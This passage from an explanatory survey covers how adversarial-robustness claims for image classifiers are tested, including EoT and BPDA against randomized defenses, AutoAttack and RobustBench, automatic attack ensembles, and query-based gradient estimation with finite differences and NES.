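Athalye and colleagues' result against random resizing and padding held under the strictest of these rules, with 10 misclassifications out of 10. For stochastic activation pruning at a budget of 0.031, accuracy was somewhat below 10% under that rule and 0% under the ordinary one. A random model's robust accuracy therefore means little unless the success rule is stated, and figures obtained under different rules are not comparable.

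The right rule for counting an attack as successful depends on what the attacker can do. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one mistake. If the model labels the image correctly with probability p on each run, it labels it correctly on all N runs with probability p^N. The paper compares randomized smoothing, a defense that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, with a version that reuses the same noise every time. The random version became less robust as the attacker made more attempts, while the fixed version's robustness did not change. But this rule also counts mistakes the model would make without an attack. If the model labels an unaltered image correctly 99% of the time, it has a 63% chance of making at least one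 error in 100 runs. Accuracy on unaltered images should therefore be measured by the same rule.

An evaluator can also apply the rule by accident. A PGD implementation that checks the label after every step and stops at the first error gives a random model many chances to fail. With a 5% error rate per run, 100 checks would produce at least one error 99.4% of the time, even if the attack had changed nothing. The evaluator should therefore choose the final image before testing it on fresh random draws.

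### When the gradient itself is wrong

Averaging reduces noise, but it can't correct a gradient that is wrong on every draw. Suppose a defense rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth. Moving a pixel from 0.47 to 0.48 leaves the rounded value at 0.5. The derivative is zero there and almost everywhere else, so averaging it over many draws still gives zero.

For such cases, Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass, which computes the model's output, but replaces the operation that has no useful gradient with a smooth substitute on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. For rounding, the substitute can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. If t is the defense's preprocessing and f is the classifier behind it, an attacker using the identity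 computes u = t(z), takes the gradient of f's loss at u, and uses it as the gradient at z. When the substitute was also used on the forward pass, the attack was either completely ineffective or many times less effective, because it was optimizing against a different model from the one under test.

Whether an attack needs EoT, BPDA or both depends on the preprocessing. Random cropping and rescaling have usable derivatives, so EoT alone was enough to defeat them. JPEG compression and reducing the number of color levels are not random, but their derivatives are useless, so they required BPDA alone. Guo and colleagues had also proposed two defenses with both problems. One drops random pixels and fills them in again, and the other, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from patches of unaltered images. To attack these, Athalye and colleagues applied BPDA to each random draw and averaged the resulting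 gradients:

v = (1/k) Σᵢ ∇L_f(uᵢ, c), with uᵢ = tᵢ(z),

where L_f is the loss of the classifier without the preprocessing. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest of Guo and colleagues' defenses, at the smallest budget they had considered.

A poor substitute can still make the attack fail. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) re-examined Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defense that applies many image transformations in random order, some without usable derivatives. BaRT's developers had used approximate gradients and reported a robust accuracy 24 times that of adversarial training, but a stronger attack later broke the defense. In *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, Xiao and Zheng (2019) built a defense that is especially difficult to approximate. Before classifying an image, the defense perturbs it with its own adversarial attack,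 which starts from a random point and targets a second network. BPDA worked when this preprocessing took up to two steps but found hardly any adversarial examples when it took more than four, because the substitute's error builds up with every step. This could mean that the defense is robust, as Xiao and Zheng claim, but it could equally mean that the attack needs a better substitute, since they chose the attacks themselves.

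Some toolkits use the name EoT for a different kind of averaging. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, tests k-winners-take-all, a defense that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. This defense is not random, but its loss surface is so jagged that the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. The tutorial's "EoT" averages gradient estimates from 300 randomly perturbed copies of the image. On just five test images, robust accuracy fell from 60% with the library's plain PGD to 20%. This averaging smooths the loss of a fixed model, whereas the original EoT averages over randomness that the model will still have when it classifies the finished image.

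### Can many small steps replace averaging?

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) questioned whether EoT had been necessary. They repeated published attacks on five defenses with only one random draw per step, changing the number or size of the steps where needed. The table shows the number of gradients per image and the attack's success rate. In the attack on k-winners-take-all, "EoT" meant averaging over noise that the attacker added.

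| Defense | With averaging | One draw per step |
|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 gradients, 100% | 1,000 gradients, 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 gradients, 100% | 200 gradients, 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 gradients, 100% | 500 gradients, 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100,000 gradients, 100% | 40,000 gradients, 98.4% |
| Noise-based detection of adversarial inputs | 4,000 gradients, 100% | 4,000 gradients, 96.1% |

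Their explanation is that PGD already averages over its steps, since random errors in successive steps partly cancel. In the first example, the pixel's gradient has the right sign 63% of the time. If its mean gradient stays the same as the image changes, the pixel's best value is at the upper edge of the budget. With one draw per step, it ends up around 0.37/(0.63 − 0.37), or 1.4, steps below the edge. This leaves about a third of the budget unused if each step is a quarter of the budget, but less than 4% if each step is a fortieth. Averaging 10 draws while keeping the larger steps leaves about 5% unused. The small steps are therefore about as precise, though they need about 150 gradients to travel from the original image to the edge, compared with about 60 for the averaged ones.

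Gao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in practice, reported in the appendix of *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. PGD with one draw did better with small steps, while EoT needed larger ones, so running both with the same step size can make either look weak. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) also found EoT no stronger than standard PGD against the randomized defense it proposes.

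But the mean gradient of a real network changes as the image moves, so taking many small single-draw steps doesn't always work as well as averaging several draws at each step. When Gao and colleagues attacked randomized smoothing on ImageNet with strong noise (a standard deviation of 0.5 on pixel values from 0 to 1), 100 steps with 10 draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, while 1,000 single-draw steps, which use the same number of gradients, succeeded on 34.8%. These were targeted attacks, which Gao and colleagues expect to benefit more from precise gradients. They advise evaluators to try ordinary attacks before EoT, because a defense that falls to plain PGD is weaker than one that falls only to EoT. If plain PGD fails against a random defense, the evaluator still has to try EoT.

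### How many draws?

The required k grows with the square of the noise. For the sign of a gradient entry to be right 95% of the time, k must be about (1.64 × noise/mean)², which is 25 draws if the noise is 3 times the mean and about 270 if it is 10 times the mean. This ratio varies between defenses and between pixels, so no single k suits them all.

The number of draws therefore varies between published tests. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) used 10 because more brought no significant gain. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) created adversarial images on a substitute model and tried them on other models. Increasing the draws from 1 to 5 made this attack much more successful. Using 10 added little and took far longer, because memory limits prevented the draws from running in parallel.

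*DRIFT* (2025) attacked its own randomized defense with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step, and robust accuracy fell with each increase at every perturbation budget. Doubling the draws from 10 to 20 lowered it by 1.06 percentage points at a budget of 1/255 and by 6.34 points at 8/255. Going from 5 to 20 draws lowered it by about 19 points at the larger budgets. An evaluation with 5 draws would therefore have overstated the defense's robustness, and 20 may still be too few. A safer procedure is to keep doubling the number of draws per step, k, until robust accuracy stops falling, and to report the results for every k. AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses also averages over draws, so it too can overstate robustness if it uses too few.

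Attacks that don't use gradients can also average over a defense's randomness. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested randomized defenses on CIFAR-10 with Square Attack, averaging the model's outputs over k queries for each candidate image. With k = 10, the attack needs 10,000 queries for 1,000 steps. The averaged attack succeeded on almost 80% of images against one earlier defense and 70% against two others, but it succeeded less often against the paper's own defense.

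Even with a very large k, EoT gives only the best direction on average, which may be a poor direction for any particular draw. Yuezhang and Wei (2025) argue in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that this happens with diffusion purification, a defense that cleans images with a generative model, and that EoT therefore doesn't remove the gradient masking. They separate the effect of randomness by fixing the draw and attacking the resulting deterministic model. This attacker knows the draw, which the usual threat model keeps secret. Low accuracy under this attack therefore doesn't refute a claim about an attacker who can't see the draw, but it does show how much of the defense's apparent robustness depends on that secrecy.

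## What does AutoAttack run, and how much did it change reported robustness?

AutoAttack runs four attacks with settings that stay the same for every model and dataset. The user supplies the model, the norm and the perturbation budget. Even evaluators who tried to follow published guidelines had overestimated robustness. Croce and Hein blamed the lack of a test that works without retuning for each new defense, so they fixed the settings. Two of the attacks use APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that needs only the model's scores.

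### How APGD sets its step size

Instead of PGD's fixed steps, APGD starts with very large ones, which let it explore the whole allowed region, and halves them when progress slows. Its steps also have momentum, which means that each one repeats part of the previous move. Under l-infinity, APGD first takes an ordinary PGD step of size η from the current image zᵏ, where P stands for projection onto the allowed set:

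y = P(zᵏ + η · sign(∇ₓL(zᵏ, c))).

It then goes three quarters of the way to y, adds a quarter of its last move, and projects again:

zᵏ⁺¹ = P(zᵏ + 0.75 · (y − zᵏ) + 0.25 · (zᵏ − zᵏ⁻¹)).

For an l2 budget, the direction of the step changes as it does in PGD.

The step size η starts at 2ε, the full width of the range in which a pixel value may move. With steps of that length, plain PGD would move every pixel with a nonzero derivative to an edge of its range. Momentum lets APGD reach the values in between. Suppose ε is 0.04, a pixel's change went from −0.01 to 0.01 in the last step, and its derivative is now negative. A step of 0.08 leads to −0.07, which projection moves to −0.04. APGD then adds three quarters of the move from 0.01 to −0.04 (−0.0375) and a quarter of the previous move (+0.005) to 0.01, so the pixel's change becomes −0.0225.

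APGD considers halving η only at certain checkpoints, whose positions depend on the total number of steps N. The first comes after 0.22N steps. Each later gap is 0.03N shorter than the one before it, but never shorter than 0.06N. With 100 steps, the gaps are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, so the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

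1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

At the first checkpoint, for example, η stays at 2ε only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. The second condition detects loops that the first one misses. If a run cycles through four points, with the loss rising on three steps and falling on the fourth, exactly 75% of its steps raise the loss, but the highest loss it has found never increases.

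Each time APGD halves its step size, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far, because a finer search makes most sense around the best candidate. If it halves the step size at each of the first seven checkpoints, the step size falls from 2ε to ε/64.

Since the checkpoints scale with N, APGD explores for longer in a longer run. Croce and Hein tested this on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, with APGD runs of 25 to 1,000 steps. The longer runs raised the loss more slowly at first but reached a higher final loss. They also ran fixed-step PGD for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. Except at extremely small step sizes, the loss leveled off after a few steps, and at every step size it ended lower than APGD's. Running PGD for many steps is therefore poor evidence that the attack was strong.

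The comparison on 43 l-infinity models mentioned earlier gave each attack 100 steps and 5 restarts. It tested fixed-step PGD with three step sizes, each with and without momentum. The table gives average robust accuracy, and its fixed-step column shows the version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

| Loss | Fixed-step PGD | APGD | Models on which APGD beat all six fixed-step versions |
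|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Highest wrong logit minus correct logit | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

APGD does better by about one or two points on average, whichever loss it uses. It did worse mainly on the models with masked gradients where steps of 2ε work best.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

DLR stands for difference of logits ratio. Croce and Hein introduced it because a model with very large logits can flatten the cross-entropy loss. The loss in the table's second row, the margin loss, doesn't flatten in the same way, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits, so extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. DLR removes this dependence by dividing the margin by another difference between logits. If g₍₁₎, g₍₂₎, g₍₃₎ and so on are the logits from highest to lowest, then

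DLR = −(g_c − highest wrong logit) / (g₍₁₎ − g₍₃₎).

For logits (5, 3, 1) with the first class correct, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. For (500, 300, 100) it is −200/400, also −0.5. Multiplying a model's logits by 100 therefore doesn't change the loss or its input gradient, and neither does adding the same number to every logit. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the model is right, and positive only when the model is wrong.

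The denominator uses the third-highest logit because, with the second-highest, the ratio for any correctly classified image would be −(g₍₁₎ − g₍₂₎)/(g₍₁₎ − g₍₂₎) = −1, with a gradient of zero. With the third-highest, the loss rises as the second-highest logit gets closer to the correct class's logit. In the example, raising the second logit from 3 to 4 raises the loss from −0.5 to −0.25. The loss can also rise without the image getting closer to misclassification. Lowering the third logit from 1 to −1 raises the loss from −0.5 to −0.33 but leaves the margin between the top two logits at 2.

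AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at a chosen wrong class t:

Targeted DLR = −(g_c − g_t) / (g₍₁₎ − (g₍₃₎ + g₍₄₎)/2).

Averaging the third- and fourth-highest logits keeps the loss from being constant when t is the third-highest class. It also means the targeted loss needs a model with at least four classes.

The targeted attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet. Croce and Hein compared this attack with an untargeted attack on the DLR loss with five random restarts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack gave lower robust accuracy for 35 of 36 models, in one case by 12.48 points. Part of this advantage may come from running nine times instead of five. On MNIST the untargeted attack was usually stronger, but Square Attack beat both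 there, so Croce and Hein kept the targeted version.

AutoAttack's other APGD run uses untargeted cross-entropy. Croce and Hein kept this loss because it is widely used and works best on randomized defenses.

### FAB and Square Attack

APGD searches for the highest loss within the budget ε. FAB, short for fast adaptive boundary, searches for the misclassified image closest to the original, and the attack succeeds if the distance between them is at most ε.

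Targeted FAB works with the margin between the correct class and one wrong class, m(z) = g_c(z) − g_t(z). The decision boundary between the two classes is the set of images where m is zero. Close to the current image z, the margin at another image w is approximately

m(z) + ∇m(z) · (w − z),

and the images where this expression is zero form a flat surface, a hyperplane. The distance from z to the hyperplane has a simple formula. It is |m(z)| divided by the Euclidean length of the gradient under l2, and |m(z)| divided by the sum of the gradient's absolute entries under l-infinity. The two-pixel classifier used earlier to explain the sign step had a margin of 0.2 and weights of 3 and −4. The formulas give 0.2/5 = 0.04 for l2 and 0.2/7, or about 0.029, for l-infinity, which are the smallest budgets that flip its label.

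That classifier is linear, so one calculation is enough. A network's decision boundary is curved, so FAB has to move toward the estimated boundary, linearize again at the new point and repeat. The targeted version computes the gradient of only one margin at a time, because computing the gradients of all the logits at every step, as an untargeted version would, takes too much time and memory when there are 100 or 1,000 classes. FAB depends on gradients, but Croce and Hein report that it seems to work even on some models with gradient masking.

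Square Attack uses no gradients. At each step, it picks a square at a random position in the image. Under l-infinity, it shifts each color channel in the square up or down, at random, to the edge of the perturbation budget. It then queries the model once and keeps the change only if it brings the model closer to a mistake.

The first squares cover about 80% of the image, or roughly 29 × 29 pixels of a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image, and later ones are smaller. AutoAttack follows a size schedule meant for 10,000 queries but stops after 5,000, so it never uses the smallest squares.

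### The standard configuration

For a model without a random component, AutoAttack always runs the following.

| Attack | Runs per image | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 1 | 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD on DLR | 9, one for each target class | 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | 9, one for each target class | 100 steps |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries |

An image that withstands every attack goes through 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries. Many images need far fewer because, as *RobustBench* explains, each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Running APGD first saves time because it is the fastest of the attacks and takes one forward and one backward pass per step.

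The *RobustBench* documentation includes an example with 50 CIFAR-10 images and an adversarially trained model by Carmon and colleagues. The model classifies 46 of the images correctly. Ordinary PGD from another attack library reduces this to 29, or 58%. APGD on cross-entropy causes the model to misclassify 19 of the 46, which leaves 27, and APGD on DLR then adds one more, for a robust accuracy of 52%. Each image accounts for two percentage points, so the example illustrates the procedure but doesn't give a reliable estimate. On the full test set, the model's robust accuracy under complete AutoAttack is 59.53%.

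### What AutoAttack found in 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defense papers, 43 of them trained for l-infinity robustness and 6 for l2. They used the whole test set, except for ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images. On 48 of the models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. On the other, its result was within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the model's developers had obtained with an attack that took far more computation, using 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

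AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy by less than 10 points on 36 of the 49 models and by more than 10 points on the other 13. On 8 of those 13, the reduction was more than 30 points. The median reduction across all 49 models was 3.9 points. The comparison is slightly inexact because some published figures covered only part of the test set and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few models.

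After the corrections, several defenses that had been reported as state of the art were much less robust than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The most robust models all used some variation of adversarial training, and the two best on CIFAR-10 also used extra training data.

The next table shows the results of each of the four attacks. The last column gives the largest gap, on any model, between robust accuracy under that attack and under the best of the four.

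| Attack | Models on which it alone gave less than the published accuracy | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| Targeted APGD on DLR | 45 of 49 | under 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

The 70-point figure for Square Attack is probably too low. The paper's appendix lists a CIFAR-10 model with 88.55% accuracy under Square Attack but only 0.01% under targeted APGD, a gap of more than 88 points.

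Targeted APGD was the most dependable attack, and on all six l2 models it gave the same result as the full ensemble. Using it alone would have given worse results on MNIST, where Square Attack was the best or joint best attack on all nine models and beat targeted APGD by 5.56 points on one of them.

Combining the attacks usually added little to the best one. On 44 of the 49 models, AutoAttack's robust accuracy was within one percentage point of the best single attack's. The ensemble is useful mainly because the tester doesn't know beforehand which attack will fail badly on a new defense. At least one of the four attacks always worked well in these tests, though this partly reflects which defenses existed by 2020. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

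### The version for randomized defenses

For randomized defenses, Croce and Hein changed AutoAttack's configuration. APGD averages 20 gradients at each step, as EoT-PGD does, and runs once on cross-entropy and once on the untargeted DLR loss. Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 forward passes, and it stops after 1,000 steps, or about 20,000 queries per image. They left out FAB because its adversarial examples lie on or very near the decision boundary, where slight random variation in the model can restore the correct label.

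They classified each finished adversarial image five times. When several attacks had each produced an adversarial version of the same image, they used the one that the model misclassified most often. The table compares the results on CIFAR-10 with the published figures.

| Defense | Budget | Published robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of residual networks with added noise | 8/255 | 51.48% | 45.56% |
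| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 52.8% | 26.3% |
| ME-Net, without adversarial training | 8/255 | 40.8% | 18.2% |
| JEM-10 | 8/255 | 47.6% | 9.92% |
| JEM-1 | 8/255 | 41.8% | 8.15% |
| JEM-0 | 8/255 | 19.8% | 6.36% |
| JEM-10 | 4/255 | 72.6% | 47.97% |
| JEM-1 | 4/255 | 67.1% | 45.49% |
| JEM-0 | 4/255 | 50.8% | 42.55% |

All nine figures fell, seven of them by more than 10 points, but only the first three rows come from the averaged attacks. The random component of JEM, a defense by Grathwohl and colleagues, has so little influence that Croce and Hein attacked JEM-0 without averaging and reused the same images against JEM-1 and JEM-10. They also had to estimate JEM's published accuracies, partly from plots. ME-Net was so slow that they tested it on 1,000 images and report no Square Attack result for it. The evidence for this version of AutoAttack therefore comes from three models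 in two papers, and only one of those models was tested with all three attacks.

Cross-entropy did better than DLR in every row, although it is the weaker loss on most deterministic models. This is probably because it keeps lowering the probability of the correct class after the predicted label has changed, which makes the mistake more likely to persist on the next random draw.

### RobustBench

AutoAttack is the standard test behind RobustBench, whose maintainers run it on submitted models themselves. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards use budgets of 8/255 for l-infinity and, where there is an l2 leaderboard, 0.5 for l2. For ImageNet, the l-infinity budget is 4/255. *RobustBench* restricts which models may enter, because some designs make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust. An admissible model must meet three conditions:

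- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero. A model that rounds its inputs, for example, needs a special attack such as BPDA, and the maintainers see no good way to standardize one.
- Its output for a given image is always the same. They note that EoT may not be enough against random models, and that robust accuracy has a different meaning when the label can change between runs.
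- It doesn't solve an optimization problem each time it classifies an image, since computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

The second condition excludes the defenses that AutoAttack's randomized version is meant to test, so a defense's absence from the leaderboard is not evidence that it is weak. The maintainers acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard and promise to lift them once reliable standard tests exist.

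AutoAttack may still be inaccurate for a model that meets the restrictions. The software prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks, because a black-box attack should find little that white-box attacks missed. The maintainers also invite other researchers to attack the listed models with their own methods, and they publish AutoAttack's figure alongside the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

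This second figure determines the order at the top of the CIFAR-10 l-infinity leaderboard. RobustBench ranks a large convolutional network by Bartoldson and colleagues from 2024 first. The network was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, and it labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack. In second place is MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the same network to make its internal features sparser. MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, enough for first place. But APGD combined with BPDA, which took the new operation into account, lowered this to 73.10%, 0.61 points below the AutoAttack score of the network without the addition.

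The highest reported robust accuracy has still risen considerably. Carmon and colleagues' model, the most robust of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, now ranks 35th among the downloadable models, about 14 points behind the leader. The newest models near the top date from 2024, and in August 2025 Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last change to the benchmark's code as 31 March 2025, so the leaderboard may not reflect more recent progress.

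### Building an ensemble automatically

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's attacks and their step counts by hand. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) automates this choice with a method called AutoAE. AutoAE starts with a pool of candidate attacks, a model and a set of images that the model classifies correctly. It repeatedly adds the attack and step count that break the most additional images per step. It stops when no candidate breaks any more images or when the next one would exceed a limit on total steps.

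Suppose attack A breaks 30 of 100 images in 10 steps, and attack B breaks 50 in 50 steps. AutoAE chooses A first because it breaks three images per step, while B breaks one. If A has already broken 25 of B's 50 images, B would add only 0.5 new images per step. An attack C that breaks 12 images in 10 steps, none of them among A's 30, would add 1.2 per step, so AutoAE would choose it before B. AutoAE therefore favors attacks that break images the ensemble has not yet broken, even if those attacks are weak by themselves.

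Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting ensemble breaks at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the images that the best possible ensemble from the same pool could break in the same number of steps. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that adding an attack to a larger ensemble never helps more than adding it to a smaller one. The guarantee is loose, because if the best ensemble could break half the images, AutoAE's ensemble is guaranteed to break only about 32%. It also applies only to the model and images that AutoAE used to build the ensemble.

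Liu and colleagues built one attack ensemble for l-infinity and one for l2, each using a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, and applied them unchanged to 45 leading defenses from RobustBench. In all but one case, the ensembles gave a robust accuracy no higher than AutoAttack or an earlier automatic method did. For 29 defenses, the robust accuracy was lower than any previously known figure.

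However, a new lowest figure can be a very small improvement. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which many researchers use to test new attacks, *RobustBench* found that the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 points. AutoAE's success supports choosing attacks automatically, but it chooses from a pool of existing attacks, including AutoAttack's, so it can't find adversarial examples that every attack in the pool misses.

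## How does the Bandits attack work without gradients?

Like PGD, Bandits increases the loss in small steps and uses projection to stay within the perturbation budget. A score-based black-box attacker can't compute the input gradient, so Bandits estimates it from the loss values at the points it queries. It needs a useful estimate from few queries, since each one takes time and may cost money. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a commercial image classifier that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions. At that price, an attack with a million queries would cost about $2,400.

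### Finite differences

The loss at two nearby points gives the slope between them. For a direction v and a small distance τ,

∇L(x)·v ≈ (L(x + τv) − L(x)) / τ.

The left side is the directional derivative, the rate at which the loss changes as the image moves along v. Suppose the loss is 0.420 at x and falls to 0.370 when the second pixel value increases by 0.01. The estimated derivative with respect to that pixel value is (0.370 − 0.420)/0.01 = −5.

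Repeating this for every pixel value gives the whole gradient. The Inception v3 network takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colors, or 268,203 values. One gradient therefore takes 268,204 queries, one at the original image and one for each value. Querying on both sides of x is more accurate, because the effect of the loss's curvature cancels out, but it takes two queries per value. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) gives a figure of about half a million queries per attack step for this two-sided version.

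A shorter probe τ gives a more accurate slope until the change in the loss becomes too small to measure. For a loss near 0.42, adjacent single-precision numbers are about 3 × 10⁻⁸ apart. If the loss has a derivative of 0.01 with respect to a pixel value, moving that value by 10⁻⁶ changes the loss by only 10⁻⁸, which can disappear in rounding.

A longer probe can detect changes that the derivative misses. With the earlier defense that rounds pixel values to the nearest tenth, a probe of 0.1 from 0.47 moves the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6. But finite differences don't get around every kind of gradient masking. If the model is so confident that its loss rounds to zero at both points, the estimated slope is also zero.

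### A rough gradient is enough

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues tested how accurate the gradient has to be for an attack to work. They took a single FGSM step with an l-infinity budget of 0.05 on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, using the correct sign for some of the pixel values and random signs for the rest. When they set a randomly chosen 20% of the signs correctly, the network misclassified more than 60% of the images.

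About 60% of the signs are right in this test, because half of the random ones match by chance. Right signs outnumber wrong ones by 20% of the pixel values, so to first order the loss rises on average about a fifth as much as with the true gradient. The misclassification rate may also include images that the network got wrong before the attack. Inception v3 has an accuracy of 78% on ImageNet, so these could make up about a fifth of the images.

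In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) repeated the experiment with networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When they set the signs correctly for the 30% of pixel values with the largest derivatives, each network misclassified about 70% of the images.

### Random directions instead of single pixels

Natural evolution strategies (NES) is a general method for optimizing a function without derivatives, and the paper on limited queries by Ilyas and colleagues used it to attack image classifiers. Instead of testing one pixel value at a time, NES changes all of them at once along a random direction u, whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. It measures the slope along n such directions and averages the directions, each weighted by its slope:

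ĝ = (1/n) Σᵢ [(L(x + τuᵢ) − L(x − τuᵢ)) / 2τ] · uᵢ.

Close to x, the term in brackets is approximately ∇L·uᵢ. Entry j of (∇L·u)u is the sum over m of (∇L)ₘuₘuⱼ. The product uₘuⱼ averages 0 when m and j differ and 1 when they are equal, so entry j averages (∇L)ⱼ and the estimate is correct on average.

The attack then takes a PGD step with ĝ in place of the gradient. In a targeted test on Inception v3 with an l-infinity budget of 0.05, the attack made the model output the chosen wrong label for 99.2% of 1,000 images. It used a median of 11,550 queries, less than a twentieth of the number needed to estimate one full gradient by finite differences.

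A single NES estimate of the gradient is very inaccurate. One measure of its accuracy is its cosine similarity with the true gradient, which is the inner product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To first order, an l2 step along an estimate with cosine similarity c raises the loss c times as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient.

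With k random directions in d dimensions, the cosine between the NES estimate and the true gradient is about √(k/d), because k directions capture, on average, a share k/d of the gradient's squared length. For 100 directions in 268,203 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.019. Reaching a cosine of 0.2, which would raise the loss a fifth as much as the true gradient, takes about 10,700 directions. NES can still succeed because it takes many steps and the random errors partly cancel, as they do when PGD uses one draw per step against a randomized defense.

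### NES and least squares

Least squares combines the same measurements in a different way, by looking for a gradient that would have produced them. When k is smaller than d, infinitely many gradients fit, and the method takes the shortest. Let g be the true gradient, A the matrix whose rows are the k directions, and y = Ag the measured slopes. Up to a constant factor, the two estimates are

- NES: Aᵀy
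- Least squares: Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

Suppose a two-pixel image has the gradient (1, 0), and the attacker measures a slope of 1 along (1, 0) and 0.6 along (0.6, 0.8). NES adds 1 × (1, 0) and 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) to get (1.36, 0.48), which is tilted because NES counts the overlap between the two directions twice. Least squares corrects for the overlap and returns (1, 0). If the directions were perpendicular and of length 1, AAᵀ would be the identity matrix and the two methods would agree.

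Random directions in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. In d = 268,203 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about 1/√d, or 0.002. AAᵀ is therefore close to a multiple of the identity, and NES and least squares give nearly the same estimate of the gradient.

Ilyas and colleagues use this near-equality to argue that NES is close to optimal. They prove or cite theorems showing that least squares has the smallest error of any estimator of a certain kind when nothing is known about the gradient in advance. They conclude that an attack can do substantially better only by using prior knowledge.

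Their proof of the near-equality is weaker than it looks. They scale the random directions to a length of about 1 and show that, with probability at least 1 − p,

ĝ_LS·g − ĝ_NES·g ≤ C · √((k/d) · log³(k/p)) · ‖g‖²,

where ĝ_LS and ĝ_NES are the two estimates and C is a constant. They argue that the right side becomes vanishingly small when k is much smaller than d. But the inner products on the left shrink even faster. The NES product is the sum of k squared slopes, each averaging ‖g‖²/d, and the least-squares product is the squared length of g's projection onto k random directions. Both therefore average (k/d)‖g‖².

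For the paper's example of k = 100 queries and d = 300,000, the least-squares and NES products are each about 0.00033‖g‖². The factor √(k/d) alone is 0.018, about 55 times larger, so a bound of this size would hold even for an estimator that always returned zero. With the constants and logarithms included, the bound is 1.25‖g‖². This is uninformative because the least-squares product can't exceed ‖g‖² and the NES product can't be negative, so their difference never exceeds ‖g‖². For 10 queries, the stated bound is 0.5‖g‖², about 15,000 times the expected size of either product.

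The conclusion is still right. With k directions in d dimensions, the expected squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients is k/d for least squares and about k/(k + d) for NES. For k = 100 and d = 268,203, the two cosines differ by only about 0.02%.

### What an attacker knows before querying

Ilyas and colleagues found two regularities in the gradients of image classifiers that can serve as priors, meaning knowledge about the gradient that the attacker has before querying. They also tested whether most entries of the gradient are close to zero, which would let an attacker use compressed sensing, a set of methods for recovering such vectors from few measurements. The gradients of 5,000 ImageNet photographs didn't have this structure, either in the pixel values themselves or after two standard changes of coordinates.

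One prior is that the gradient changes little from step to step. Along the path of NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, the true gradients at successive steps typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. They remained correlated even with l2 steps of length 4.0, which the paper describes as typical of a whole perturbation budget. An attacker can therefore start each new estimate from the previous one. Moon and colleagues compare the use of this time prior with momentum.

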